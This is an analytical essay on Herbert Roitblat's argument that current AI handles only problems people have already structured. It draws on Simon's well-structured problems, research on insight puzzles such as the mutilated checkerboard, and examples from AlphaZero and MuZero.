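# Herbert Roitblat on well-posed problems, insight problems and the limits of AI

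## Roitblat's claim and the idea of a problem space

Herbert Roitblat, a psychologist and data scientist, wrote *Algorithms Are Not Enough* (2020), a book about what artificial intelligence (AI) still lacks. According to the Electronic Discovery Institute's *The Executive team*, he earned a doctorate in psychology at Berkeley, was a professor at the University of Hawaii from 1985 to 2002, wrote on dolphin biosonar, and co-founded DolphinSearch, whose software helped lawyers sift documents, and OrcaTec. Roitblat thinks that artificial general intelligence, a system that can solve the full range of problems people solve, may be possible, and the book sets out the abilities it would need.

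Roitblat argues that AI programs succeed after people have framed a problem for them by choosing how to describe it, which steps the program may take and what counts as success. The programs fail at insight problems, where the main difficulty is finding a description that makes the solution easy. A general intelligence would have to do the framing itself. He writes in the book that "computers will need the capability to define and structure their own problems" (quoted in *Why AI can't solve unknown problems*, a 2021 TechTalks review).

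### Problems as spaces to search

The vocabulary for this claim comes largely from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. From the mid-1950s, they wrote programs that proved theorems and solved puzzles, and compared the programs with people doing the same tasks. In *Human Problem Solving*, they distinguish the task as an experimenter defines it from the task as the solver represents it. The solver's version is the problem space, which consists of the starting state, the goal state, all the states between them, and the moves that link them. A representation is the description of the problem that the solver works from. It determines what counts as a state, a move and a relevant feature.

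The three-disc Tower of Hanoi has a problem space small enough to write out in full. Three discs of different sizes sit on the first of three pegs, A, B and C, with the largest at the bottom, and the player has to rebuild the tower on C. The player moves one disc at a time, taking only the top disc from a peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Since the size rule fixes the order of the discs on any peg, a list of which peg holds each disc describes a state completely. Each of the three discs can be on any of three pegs, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states. If the letters stand for the positions of the small, medium and large disc in that order, the start is AAA and the goal is CCC. The player has two legal moves from each of the three states with all the discs on one peg, and three from each of the other 24. The player can undo any move, so a single line can represent a move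 and its reverse, and the space is a network of 27 points and (24 × 3 + 3 × 2) / 2 = 39 lines.

Solving the puzzle means finding a route through this network. The shortest route is AAA, CAA, CBA, BBA, BBC, ABC, ACC, CCC, which takes seven moves. No route can be shorter, because the large disc has to move at least once, and it can move only when both smaller discs are on the peg it is neither leaving nor entering. Moving the smaller discs to that peg takes at least three moves, moving the large disc takes at least one, and moving the smaller discs back on top of it takes at least three more.

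Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver (GPS) was a program for searching such spaces. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, lists what it needed before it could start:

- a description of the goal, or a test for it
- terms for describing states
- operators (the moves), with the conditions for using them
- a set of differences that can hold between two states, with tests to detect them
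- a table pairing each difference with the operators that help to remove it

In the Tower of Hanoi, one such difference is that the large disc is not yet on C. The table pairs this difference with moving the large disc. The rules forbid that move while smaller discs are in the way, so clearing them becomes a new, smaller goal.

Computers came to play chess well in the same way. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, recalls that Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1979 that winning at chess would require general intelligence. The successful programs used a much narrower method. Their designers represented the game as a tree, with the current position as the root and each legal move or reply as a branch to a new position. With about thirty legal moves in a typical position, looking ahead two moves by each side produces roughly 800,000 lines of play.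 No program can follow every line to the end of the game, so the designers also supplied an evaluation function, which gives each position an approximate score. The program picks the move with the best score it can secure against good replies.

Roitblat credits the tree to a person, perhaps the psychologist Adriaan de Groot in 1946 or the mathematician Claude Shannon in 1950. Programmers then still needed better search algorithms and enough computing power. He also notes that chess suits this treatment well because both players see the whole position, there are no dice, and the weight or shape of the pieces doesn't affect the game.

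### Well-structured problems and path problems

Roitblat takes his definition of a well-structured problem from Simon's 1973 paper. Simon thought a formal definition impossible and offered a list of characteristics instead. A problem is well structured to the extent that it has some or all of them:

1. A definite test exists for any proposed solution, along with a mechanical way to apply it.
2. At least one problem space has room for the starting state, the goal state and every other state the solver may reach or consider.
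3. The space can represent the legal moves, and also moves that a solver might think about without being allowed to make them.
4. It can represent any knowledge that the solver can acquire about the problem.
5. If solving the problem means acting on the physical world, the space captures exactly how the world will respond.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

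The Tower of Hanoi seems to pass easily. Even if a player also considers forbidden stacks, with large discs on small ones, there are only 60 arrangements instead of 27.

Roitblat keeps the core of the list, which is the test, the space and the set of moves. He uses the term "path problem" for cases where someone else gives the solver all three. In *AI Is No Match for the Quirks of Human Intelligence*, a 2021 article adapted from the book, he defines it as a problem that comes with a representation, including a starting state, a goal state and the operators for moving between states. The solver then has to find a sequence of moves. In *Insight Problem Solving*, Batchelder and Alexander (2012) define "move problems" in almost the same words and trace them to Newell and Simon.

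Roitblat does add one feature that is missing from Simon's list. He writes that the solver of a path problem can usually judge how close the current state is to the goal, and that most machine learning depends on this judgment. Having a definite test for a solution does not guarantee that the solver can judge this. Along the seven-move route above, the number of discs on peg C runs 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3. A player who measured progress by counting those discs would refuse the third move, which takes the small disc off C, and would miss the shortest solution. So even for a puzzle with 27 states, somebody has to find a good measure of progress in addition to having a test for a solution.

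Writers on AI also call well-structured problems "well-formed" or "well-posed". In mathematics, "well-posed" has a technical meaning that goes back to Jacques Hadamard. A problem is well-posed if it has a solution, the solution is unique, and small changes in the data produce only small changes in the solution. A problem can be well structured without being well-posed in this sense. The Tower of Hanoi is about as well structured as a problem can be, but its solution is not unique, because many different sequences of moves solve it.

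### Climate policy and the architect's house

An ill-structured problem lacks a fixed problem space, a fixed set of moves or a clear test for a solution. Roitblat gives climate change as an example. A government could frame the problem as removing carbon from the atmosphere, emitting less of it, or protecting people from the effects. Protection could mean, for example, raising Venice or building flood barriers at the entrance to its lagoon. Each framing has its own states, moves and measure of success. Tons of carbon captured and days of flooding avoided can both be counted, but neither measure is enough to decide which project to pursue. Roitblat adds that even after a government has acted, nobody can determine definitively whether the solution worked. He concedes that climate change may be too much to ask of any machine, but thinks ordinary people face smaller problems of the same form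 every day.

Simon wrote his paper to argue that the two classes are closer than this makes them look. He called the boundary between them "vague, fluid and not susceptible to formalization".

He argues in part that the standard examples of well-structured problems fail his own criteria. Proving theorems in formal logic seems well structured because a mechanical checker can test any proof and the rules of inference fix the legal moves. But a person may settle a question in the propositional calculus with a truth table, or borrow the plan of another proof, and that knowledge lies outside the space of formulas in which the problem was set. Similarly, in the Tower of Hanoi, the argument that seven moves is the minimum concerns two-disc towers in general, and no route through the 27 states contains it.

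Chess also fails to qualify as well structured, but for a different reason. A best move exists in principle, but a real player can only estimate which move that is, and the opponent's replies repeatedly differ from what the player predicted. Simon concluded that chess is well structured over a single move but ill structured over a whole game. He wrote that problems as they arise in the world are ill structured and become well structured "only in the process of being prepared for the problem solvers".

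Roitblat's example from the other side of the boundary is an architect who designs a house without simply using a standard plan. The architect starts with no definite test for a good house. A problem space would have to cover every structure the architect might consider, from truss roofs to geodesic domes, and every material, including ice and camel's hides. Drawings and models also predict the finished building imperfectly. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, for example, often leaked, which he presumably did not intend.

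Yet the architect deals with only part of this at a time. The client states some needs and a budget. The words "design a house" bring to mind a floor plan and a structure; the structure brings to mind support, roofing and utilities; the utilities include heating. By then the architect has a well-structured problem, which is to hold 70 degrees indoors when it is 5 below zero outside and the walls lose heat at a known rate. Simon proposed that a machine could work the same way, by alternating between two parts. A program like GPS works on the current small problem, while a retrieval system detects features of the work so far, fetches relevant facts, constraints and alternatives from a large memory, and uses them to change the problem space.

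Simon acknowledged that the method has drawbacks. A later decision can undo an earlier one without the architect noticing, and an architect who starts with the facade will end up with a different house from one who starts with the rooms. But large organizations work in much the same way. Simon quotes an account from the 1920s of how the British Admiralty designed a battleship. Some fourteen departments helped settle the final details, each working on a fairly well-structured piece of a problem that as a whole met none of his criteria.

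Simon argued that the programs of 1973 already handled aspects of ill-structured problems, and he saw no reason to expect that the rest would require qualitatively new mechanisms. He suggested that perhaps only the size of the relevant body of knowledge separates ill-structured problems from well-structured ones. He had some evidence. An early chess program used features of the position to trigger separate move generators for goals such as king safety, and Simon and J. R. Hayes had just built a program that read puzzle instructions in English and turned them into input for a solver like GPS. That program did construct a representation, though only for relatively simple problems. His architect example existed only on paper. His conclusion about mechanisms was therefore a hopeful forecast, and he admitted that researchers had little experience with large memories of the kind he described and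 that unforeseen difficulties might appear.

### Where Roitblat and Simon part

Roitblat and Simon agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Both think that problems usually arrive without structure and that somebody has to supply it, and neither sees a barrier in principle to a machine supplying it. Simon conceded that much of the effort in problem solving goes into structuring problems, and only a fraction into solving them afterward.

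Simon would not go further and say that structuring a problem is the *real* problem solving. He and Newell had argued that if it were, a person given several tasks of the same type would find only the first one a problem, since the later ones need no new problem space. This is a good reply, because someone who understands the rules of chess still has to find a move. But it shows only that search is real work, and leaves open whether a program that searches well can also set up the space.

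Simon saw a continuum between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and expected existing methods to extend along it as computer memories grew. Roitblat treats them as different kinds of problem, and writes that general intelligence will require inventions and discoveries that nobody has yet made. He borrows Simon's definition but does not answer Simon's argument that the boundary is fluid. This leaves a gap in his case, because if chess and theorem proving are partly ill structured, success at them cannot show that AI is confined to well-structured problems.

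Simon's account also does not fully explain where a new problem space comes from. His architect builds one mostly by recalling materials, constraints and methods from memory. Roitblat told TechTalks that the newer approaches to machine learning "all still involve navigating within a pre-structured space" and do not address where that space comes from. Recall explains well enough how an architect who knows about geodesic domes comes to consider one. It explains less about how a solver finds a way of seeing the problem that is not in memory, or that is in memory but that nothing in the problem brings to mind. Roitblat's case for a difference in kind depends on that solver.

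## Insight problems and whether they differ in kind

According to Roitblat, the solver of an insight problem is not given a representation, cannot tell along the way whether they are making progress, and finishes quickly once they find the right representation. Whether insight problems differ in kind from path problems depends on how well these three features describe them, and on whether finding a representation is itself a form of search.

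### Socks, strings and a bookworm

In one of Roitblat's examples, a drawer holds black and brown socks in a ratio of five to four, and someone must work out how many to take out to be certain of a matching pair. The answer is three, whatever the ratio, because three socks in two colors must include two of the same color. Many educated people instead treat this as a sampling question and try to work out from the ratio how large a sample they need.

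Another example is the two-string problem, which the psychologist Norman Maier studied in 1931. A person has to tie together two strings that hang from a ceiling, too far apart to reach both at once. The room also contains a table, a wrench, a screwdriver and a lighter. The solution is to tie a tool to one string, set that string swinging, and catch it while holding the other.

Roitblat writes that a path problem comes with a starting state, a goal state and operators, and that in an insight problem "the solver is given none of these". His own examples don't fit this description. Both puzzles state a goal, and anyone can check a proposed answer. Maier's puzzle also includes a starting state and the tools, and omits only the idea of using a screwdriver as a weight. The sock puzzle gives too much information, because the ratio suggests a representation that doesn't lead to the solution. Batchelder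 and Alexander more accurately say that an insight problem allows several representations, and that the one people are likely to start with cannot lead to the solution. They think a strict definition would be unproductive and instead list eight features that insight problems tend to share, including that the solver already has all the knowledge needed for the solution.

The claim about progress holds up better. A person in Maier's room can measure the gap between an outstretched hand and the second string, but stretching further never closes it. Batchelder and Alexander describe a puzzle in which solvers who have half of the right idea get no sign that it is right. Ten volumes of 100 pages each stand in order on a shelf, and a bookworm eats from the first page of volume 1 to the last page of volume 10. How many pieces of paper does it eat through? A solver has to notice both that each piece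 of paper has two pages and that, on a shelf, the first page of volume 1 sits next to volume 2 and the last page of volume 10 sits next to volume 9. The worm therefore eats one sheet from each end volume and all 50 sheets in each of the eight volumes between them, which makes 402. Students who notice only the first fact answer 500, and those who notice only the second answer 802. Batchelder set the puzzle to more than 2,000 students over 25 years, and one solved it in the roughly ten minutes allowed.

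The quick finish after an insight is less dependable. In the nine-dot problem, a solver has to cross out a three-by-three square of dots with four straight lines, without lifting the pen. Ormerod and Ross, in *Modelling insight as a creative domain*, report that only 5% of people manage it within ten minutes. The lines have to run beyond the square, which people tend not to consider. Yet when experimenters gave the problem again to people who knew this, most still needed several attempts and many never succeeded. The new representation removed one obstacle, but people still had a lot of ordinary searching to do.

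### What a solver may have to supply

A person may have to decide which problem to work on, how to represent it, and what will count as success. Laboratory insight puzzles leave only the representation open, since the experimenter has chosen the puzzle and knows the right answer. Only the representation was open in Roitblat's story about Archimedes, too. King Hiero asked whether a crown was pure gold, and the question had a definite answer. Archimedes had to stop trying to measure the crown's irregular shape directly and instead measure the water it displaced. A government making climate policy, by contrast, has to decide which problem to solve, how to represent it, and what will count as success.

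An insight problem can therefore have a clear success criterion. A machine that found new representations for puzzles might still be unable to choose a problem worth solving or define a good outcome. Nor would a machine's inability to set goals for climate policy be evidence that it cannot find a new representation once someone else has set the goal.

### The mutilated checkerboard

A standard checkerboard has 64 squares, 32 black and 32 red. If each domino covers two adjacent squares, 32 dominoes can cover the board. If you cut off two diagonally opposite corners, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares?

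Roitblat compares two ways to find out whether 31 dominoes can cover a checkerboard with two opposite corners cut off. One is to try arrangements until one works or none are left. He considers this method hopeless for a person, because a full board alone has more than 12 million coverings. The other is to think about color. Opposite corners have the same color, so cutting off two red ones leaves 32 black squares and 30 red. Adjacent squares always differ in color, so every domino covers one of each, and 31 dominoes would have to cover 31 black squares and 31 red, which makes a covering impossible.

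The coloring argument takes a few lines and also works for a board with a thousand squares on a side. Trying arrangements answers the question for only one board, and a larger board means starting again with far more work. But the coloring argument can only prove that a board can't be covered. If someone removes both red neighbors of a black corner and two black squares elsewhere, the board has 30 squares of each color, but no domino can cover the corner.

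This puzzle is hard to place in Roitblat's division. Batchelder and Alexander classify it as a move problem, their equivalent of a path problem. Only a solver who cannot try every possibility needs insight. They report that the psychologist Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon wrote a program that tried every possibility in 758,145 domino placements, which a modern computer could do quickly. So whether the checkerboard counts as an insight problem depends partly on the solver's speed and the size of the board.

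### Search for a representation, or something else

Kaplan and Simon also gave the puzzle to people, using four kinds of board, in experiments published in 1990. The squares were blank on one board and colored on another. The other two had alternating words on the squares, "black" and "pink" on one and "bread" and "butter" on the other. All four boards posed the same problem, but they differed in how strongly they drew attention to the fact that neighboring squares form pairs. People with the bread-and-butter board solved it about twice as fast as people with the blank board, and needed fewer hints.

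Kaplan and Simon explained this as search at a higher level. A person who keeps failing to cover the board can stop looking for an arrangement and look for a better representation. They compared this to hunting for a diamond in a huge dark room, where a person who has groped about for a while might look for the light switch instead. Ormerod and Ross explain that one way to direct this second search is to notice what stays the same across failed attempts. On the checkerboard, 30 dominoes cover 30 black squares and 30 red ones, so a solver who places that many always has two black squares left over. Someone who sees this happen several times has a reason to start thinking about color.

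Roitblat quotes the diamond metaphor to describe insight problems. It fits his view that the main work is finding the right representation. But looking for a switch is also searching, and Kaplan and Simon saw no need for a separate mental process to explain insight.

The idea that insight is a distinct process goes back to the Gestalt psychologists of the early twentieth century. Öllinger and Goel (2010), in *Problem Solving*, explain that these psychologists compared insight to a drawing of a cube suddenly flipping to a different orientation. One example asks for the area of a triangle with two equal sides of length *s* and a right angle between them. A person can laboriously work out the height and the base, or turn the triangle around, see it as half of a square, and write down *s* × *s* / 2. Even the Gestalt tradition did not fully separate insight from stepwise search, since Karl Duncker,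 one of its members, combined this kind of restructuring with a search that closely resembles Newell and Simon's later theory.

A modern descendant is representational change theory, which Günther Knoblich, Stellan Ohlsson and colleagues published in 1999. They used false equations in Roman numerals made of matchsticks, such as III + I = I, which the solver has to correct by moving one match. The solution moves the upright match from the plus sign to the right-hand side, giving III − I = II. People overlook this because they have learned from arithmetic that numbers can change and operators stay fixed. According to the theory, repeated failure weakens an unhelpful constraint like this one until other ideas become available, without the solver comparing representations and picking one.

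Ormerod and Ross raise two difficulties for this account. First, the solver needs arithmetic to check the answer, so the mind would have to suppress that knowledge and use it at the same time. Second, relaxing a constraint can uncover only ideas already in the solver's memory, but some matchstick puzzles have answers such as II = II = II, a form of equation many people may never have seen.

People's sense of their own progress is also evidence for a distinct process. Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe (1987) asked people to rate, every fifteen seconds, how close they felt to a solution. The ratings rose gradually on algebra problems but stayed low on insight problems until shortly before people found the answer. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks cite this result among the evidence that people cannot report the processes behind insight.

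The ratings support Roitblat's claim that solvers cannot judge their progress, but they are weaker evidence about how people solve the problems. A person searching among representations might also not know how close the right one is. Batchelder and Alexander add that in Metcalfe's earlier work the ratings predicted when people would announce a solution, but the solutions were often wrong. The feeling of sudden insight doesn't identify insight problems either. Ormerod and Ross cite a 2018 study by Webb and colleagues in which people reported the strongest feelings of insight on anagrams, weaker ones on classic problems that supposedly need no insight, and the weakest on classic insight problems.

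Some researchers have argued that insight must involve a special process because theories of search explain many other kinds of problem solving but have explained little about insight. *What makes an insight problem?* describes this argument and names Kaplan and Simon's work as an exception. The argument is weak even without the exception, since a theory can fail to explain something for many reasons, including a shortage of good experiments. MacLellan (2011), in *An Elaboration Account of Insight*, proposes that search alone can explain both why insight problems are difficult and why their solutions come suddenly. In this account, poor rules of thumb send the solver in the wrong direction, and once the solver has reformulated the problem, good ones make the remaining search fast.

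An experiment on matchstick squares suggests that solvers need both search and a change of representation. In Katona's five-square problem, sixteen matches form five squares, and the solver must move three matches to make four squares of equal size. Four separate squares need exactly sixteen matches, so no two squares in the answer can share a side. *Insight and Search in Katona's Five-Square Problem* reports a test with 168 participants. Some got a hint that narrowed the initial search, some got a hint that encouraged a new representation, and some got both. Either hint alone had little effect, but the two together significantly raised the share of people who solved the problem. The paper's explanation is that the initial problem space is so large that people may never get stuck badly enough to reconsider it, and that the new space is still hard to search when they do. This fits the nine-dot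 results and is evidence against the view that insight is a single step that replaces search.

### A proof without colors

Roitblat describes two ways a computer could solve the mutilated checkerboard problem: trying every arrangement of dominoes or having the insight about the squares' colors. In 2019, Marijn Heule, Benjamin Kiesl and Armin Biere found a third.

The mutilated chessboard puzzle had been notoriously hard for automatic provers. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, called it a "tough nut to crack". In *A simple formalization and proof for the mutilated chess board*, Paulson (1996) had a computer verify the result, but a person chose the representation. Paulson described the exercise as an "object lesson in choosing a good formalization".

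In *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards*, Heule, Kiesl and Biere used SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. Their formula has one true-or-false variable for each place a domino could lie and requires exactly one domino on every square. It does not represent the colors of the squares. In a 2018 competition on boards from 15 × 15 to 20 × 20, no solver could settle the two largest within 5,000 seconds. The standard solvers use a method of proof for which the shortest possible proof grows exponentially with the size of the board.

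A stronger method allowed a different argument. Two horizontal dominoes, one directly below the other, cover the same two-by-two block as two vertical dominoes side by side. Replacing the horizontal pair with the vertical pair in any complete covering would give another complete covering, so the solver can forbid the horizontal pair everywhere without changing whether a covering exists. A similar swap lets it forbid a horizontal domino directly above two vertical ones. With both patterns forbidden, so few arrangements remain that a normal solver finishes easily. Heule and colleagues produced a proof for a 50 × 50 board in about a second.

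People did much of this work. Heule and colleagues noticed the swaps while reading proofs from an earlier solver, because some steps were unusually short. They then wrote a tool to generate those steps and left the remaining cases to a SAT solver. In a companion paper, *Encoding Redundancy for Satisfaction-Driven Clause Learning*, Heule, Kiesl and Biere describe a more automatic result from SaDiCaL, a solver they built. Before SaDiCaL places another domino, it checks whether it can safely discard the current partial arrangement, for instance because another arrangement would serve equally well. It proved the 18 × 18 case in 43.88 seconds. With an older version of the check, the same program had not finished after an hour.

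People gave SaDiCaL the formula, the check and the rules for choosing what to try next. They didn't give it the coloring argument, and the program didn't find it. The check wasn't designed only for checkerboards, since it also worked on two other families of formulas that defeat standard solvers. But SaDiCaL represented the problem as domino placements from start to finish and found a much better way to prune them. So a program can solve a well-known insight problem efficiently without having the insight, and success on the puzzle is poor evidence that a solver has found a new representation.

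The colors would have helped a different kind of program. Heule and colleagues point out that someone could build them into the formula by keeping only the "at least one domino" condition for black squares and only the "at most one" condition for red squares. The person who wrote the formula would have supplied the insight, and a program that can add up conditions could then easily find the contradiction, because the black squares require at least 32 dominoes and the red squares allow at most 30.

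### Who supplies the higher space

If Kaplan and Simon are right, insight is also a path problem, but the search is through representations of the original problem. Each move changes the representation, for example by coloring the squares or dropping an assumption, and the goal is a representation that makes the original problem easy. What Roitblat considers a difference in kind would then be only a difference in the level of search.

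Roitblat could answer that somebody must supply the higher space too. Commenting on the diamond metaphor, he writes that current AI models can grope along the floor or look for a switch, but cannot change from one to the other unless their designers built in both. The higher space is also much harder to specify. Batchelder and Alexander note that there are a huge number of ways to measure similarity between states of a problem, and that the coloring idea amounts to finding one of them. In the late 1960s, someone challenged the developers of the General Problem Solver with the checkerboard problem, to see whether they could add ways of restructuring a problem to the program. As of 2012, Batchelder and Alexander knew of no such addition that worked across a variety of insight problems.

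Computer models of insight tend to support this answer. Kaplan (1988), in *AHA!*, simulated Duncker's candle problem, which asks people to fix a candle to a wall using matches and a box of tacks. The solution is to empty the box and tack it to the wall as a shelf. Kaplan's network has no special mechanism for insight, yet the conditions that made the problem harder for people also made it harder for the network. It reached a partial solution on its fourth idea when the input made the box and the tacks stand out separately, and it got stuck when the input strongly favored seeing them as one thing. But Kaplan had put every possible idea into the network in advance, including tacking up the box.

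A more recent program, PRODIGI, comes closer to finding a solution on its own. Ormerod and Ross explain that it tackles the nine-dot problem by drawing whichever lines seem to make enough progress. When none do, it examines its earlier lines, finds that they vary in properties such as length and angle, and tries varying those. It isn't given the solution, but its designers did give it the list of properties to examine.

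People would have trouble meeting the same demand, because they also start with resources they didn't create. They evolved color vision and the ability to notice patterns. They learned arithmetic from teachers, and anyone who has studied tiling problems has probably already seen a coloring argument. Kaplan and Simon's volunteers did better when an experimenter had written "bread" and "butter" on the board. Batchelder and Alexander mention that Stone Age people had the same mental processes as people today, yet needed centuries to reach ideas about fire and wheels that are now easy to teach. If every inherited resource counts as outside help, no person solves an insight problem unaided either.

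Roitblat could reply that evolution and schooling didn't prepare anyone for Maier's strings in particular, while Kaplan built his network for the candle problem. This suggests a fairer test, which can apply to people and machines alike: whether they can solve a problem without anyone having built in the representation for it. Kaplan's network fails this test. PRODIGI does better, though on a small range of puzzles. People pass it across a very wide range, but unreliably, as Batchelder's students found with the bookworm problem. The programs therefore fall short of people mainly in range. To show a difference in kind, Roitblat would need a reason why no general set of resources built into a machine could handle as wide a range of problems as the resources people inherit. He doesn't offer one, and his view that artificial general intelligence may be possible suggests that he doesn't believe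 there is one.

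## The argument that people supply the hard part

Roitblat's main case against current AI does not require insight to be a special mental process. It concerns who does which part of the work, and it has three premises:

1. Current AI systems search, or adjust numbers, within a structure that people chose.
2. Some problems have no such structure until a solver makes one.
3. A general intelligence must solve those problems too.

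Roitblat concludes that current methods will not produce general intelligence, however well they work on problems that people have prepared for them.

### Fitting one number

A very small example of machine learning illustrates premise 1. Suppose someone wants a program to learn how *y* depends on *x* from a single observation, in which *x* is 2 and *y* is 6. They choose the formula *y* = *wx*, where *w* is a number the program can change. The formula predicts 2*w* for this observation, and they choose to measure the error as (6 − 2*w*)². The program then uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes *w* in the direction that reduces the error. The slope of the error is −4(6 − 2*w*), and each step subtracts 0.1 times that slope from *w*.

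If *w* starts at 0, the error is 36 and the slope is −24, so *w* moves to 2.4. The prediction is now 4.8 and the error has fallen to 1.44. The next step takes *w* to 2.88. Every step removes four-fifths of the remaining distance to 3, the value that fits the observation exactly.

The program did only the arithmetic. A person decided that predicting *y* from *x* was worth doing, and chose the observation, the formula, the error measure, the starting value and the step size. With a step size of 0.25, *w* would jump between 0 and 6 forever. The formulas *y* = *x* + 4 and *y* = *x*² + 2 fit the observation just as well as *y* = 3*x*, but the program can't produce them, because no value of *w* turns *wx* into either one.

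Roitblat argues that people supply the hard part even for the largest models. He lists seventeen human contributions to the problem solving of generative AI, including the training data, the number and types of layers in the network, the training task, the human feedback and the prompt. He lists only one contribution by the machine, adjusting parameters by gradient descent. He calls the human share "anthropogenic debt" and thinks a model must overcome it to become generally intelligent. Giving the model credit for the whole solution, he writes, is like crediting a marathon to a runner who drove to within a few feet of the finish and walked across.

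One of Roitblat's examples is a 2024 study by Goh and colleagues, which compared diagnoses by a language model working alone with diagnoses by physicians, some of whom could use the same model. The researchers had spent considerable time refining the prompt for the model working alone. Roitblat argues that the study therefore compared a carefully written prompt with the hurried prompts of physicians who had no training in writing them.

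The count of seventeen to one means little, since it depends on how finely the work is divided. Roitblat treats the number of layers, their types and their connections as three contributions, but setting billions of parameters as one. He also credits people with representing words as vectors, which are lists of numbers. People choose how long the lists are, but training sets the numbers in them.

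The human contributions also differ in how much they help with a given problem. A carefully refined prompt for medical diagnosis may contain much of the framing, but an engineer who picks the number of layers has not helped frame a question that a user will ask a year later. The layers are more like the general resources that people inherit, and a person who has those can still solve a problem unaided.

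### Encodings that contain part of the answer

People can also build part of a solution into the way they describe the inputs. Roitblat takes this point from *The relation between linguistic structure and associative theories of language learning* (Lachter and Bever, 1988), which criticized a neural network that David Rumelhart and James McClelland built in 1986 to turn English verbs into their past tense. Lachter and Bever called this kind of hidden help TRICS, for "the representations it crucially supposes".

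Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, explain that Rumelhart and McClelland split each verb into overlapping groups of three sounds and described those by features such as whether a sound is a vowel or is voiced, meaning the vocal cords vibrate. The regular past tense depends on such features, since its ending sounds like *t* after most unvoiced consonants, as in "sacked", and like *d* after most voiced sounds, as in "sagged". The network therefore didn't have to discover voicing. Its output was also a set of features rather than a word, so for each test verb Rumelhart and McClelland picked plausible answers by hand, such as "broke" and "braked" for "break", and took the one that best matched the output.

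This supports Roitblat's view of the 1986 network, but later networks learned the past tense without the same help. Kirov and Cotterell trained networks that had no built-in information about voicing or any other feature of sounds and had to form their own description of each sound. These networks learned the correct patterns, while the 1986 network had done badly on verbs outside its training data. The 1986 network's encoding also could not distinguish some words. In Oykangand, an Australian language, *algal* means "straight" and *algalgal* means "ramrod straight", but both words contain exactly the same groups of three sounds. People still chose the verbs and the task for the newer networks, but they no longer had to supply the features that Lachter and Bever had considered crucial.

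Roitblat's own example of people helping is a program for Bongard problems, a type of visual puzzle. Each puzzle has six drawings on the left that follow one rule and six on the right that follow another, and the solver has to state the rules. One puzzle has triangles on the left and quadrilaterals on the right. In *Solving Bongard Problems With Deep Learning*, Kharagorgiev (2018) simplified the task by giving his program five drawings from each side and only requiring it to assign the remaining two to the correct sides.

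Kharagorgiev trained a network on a million generated images of shapes from 24 classes. For each puzzle, the program then searched 1,050 features that the network had formed, looking for one that separated the left drawings from the right. It answered 47 of 232 puzzles and got 41 right. Guessing would have got about half of the 47 right.

Roitblat writes that the intelligence of the system came largely from Kharagorgiev, who turned an open-ended puzzle into a choice between two options. That is fair, since the program never had to express an idea such as "triangles". But Roitblat also writes that a deep learning model could "master" the simplified problem, which overstates a result of 41 out of 232. Kharagorgiev also didn't do all the difficult work. He chose the classes of shapes, but training produced the 1,050 features. Bongard wrote that the purpose of learning was less to find a rule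 than to find "a feature space" in which a rule could separate the two sides.

### AlphaZero and the shrinking debt

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, is a harder case for Roitblat, because its designers gave it no human games and no advice on strategy. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how it learned chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. A neural network takes a position, assigns each move a probability and estimates the final result. A search procedure uses these numbers to explore promising lines of play and pick a move. AlphaZero plays against itself, and training moves the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual results. AlphaZero played a 100-game match against Stockfish, a champion chess program, and lost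 no games.

Silver and colleagues described this learning as *tabula rasa*, or from a blank slate. Roitblat disputed the description in a 2021 TechTalks article, *Building artificial intelligence*. AlphaZero did not have to learn that it was playing a game, that players take turns, or that it couldn't stack the Go stones in piles. Its designers gave it the rules, the tree of moves and a way to search it. He saw no evidence that AlphaZero could learn even another kind of board game, such as Monopoly.

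Silver and colleagues themselves list five kinds of knowledge that they supplied: inputs and outputs arranged to match the board's grid, the rules for simulating and scoring games, further details of the rules in the encoding, the typical number of legal moves, and a limit on the length of games. Roitblat also writes that they "got 'lucky'" with their representation, as Rumelhart and McClelland had, but Silver and colleagues had evidence against this. When they described chess and shogi moves as one flat list instead of arranging them on a grid, training was slightly slower and the final result was almost identical.

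MuZero, a later DeepMind program, needed less help because it plans ahead without a copy of the rules (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). It turns a position into a set of internal numbers and learns to predict how those numbers will change after each move. The numbers don't have to correspond to pieces or squares, as long as they help predict good moves, results and rewards. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and set a new record for average performance on 57 Atari video games.

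| What the program needs | Stockfish | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way to judge positions | People, with some automatic tuning | Learned | Learned |
| The consequences of moves | People | People | Learned |
| A method of search | People | People | People |
| A definition of winning | People | People | People |

Roitblat doubts that anyone can measure progress toward general intelligence by checking off abilities one by one, but his own idea of debt gives a rough measure in these games. Within a few years, designers transferred two items from people to the machine, and the programs did not get weaker. People still defined what counts as winning, and in a board game there is no reason to transfer that to the machine.

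### Features that nobody specified

AlphaZero also learned chess concepts that its designers had not built in. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from its network's activity, although it had never seen a human game and its training did not reward humanlike play.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that people did not already have. They searched AlphaZero's network for patterns behind its plans and kept those that contained information missing from human games and that another program could learn. Then they showed four top grandmasters positions illustrating these concepts. In one, most players would continue an attack on the king's side, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. After studying AlphaZero's moves,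 all four got better at finding its choices in positions based on the same concepts. The sample was small, but it shows that some of the world's best players could still learn from AlphaZero.

Roitblat had already rejected this kind of objection in his book. In a passage that TechTalks quotes, he says it is incorrect to describe deep networks as learning their own representations, because "the structure of the network determines what representations it can derive from its inputs."

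The structure does limit what a network can learn, but it doesn't determine the result. The formula *y* = *wx* allows any slope, and the observation makes it 3. Similarly, AlphaZero's structure allowed a vast number of features, and nobody chose the ones it ended up with. The structure of a human brain also limits what a person can think.

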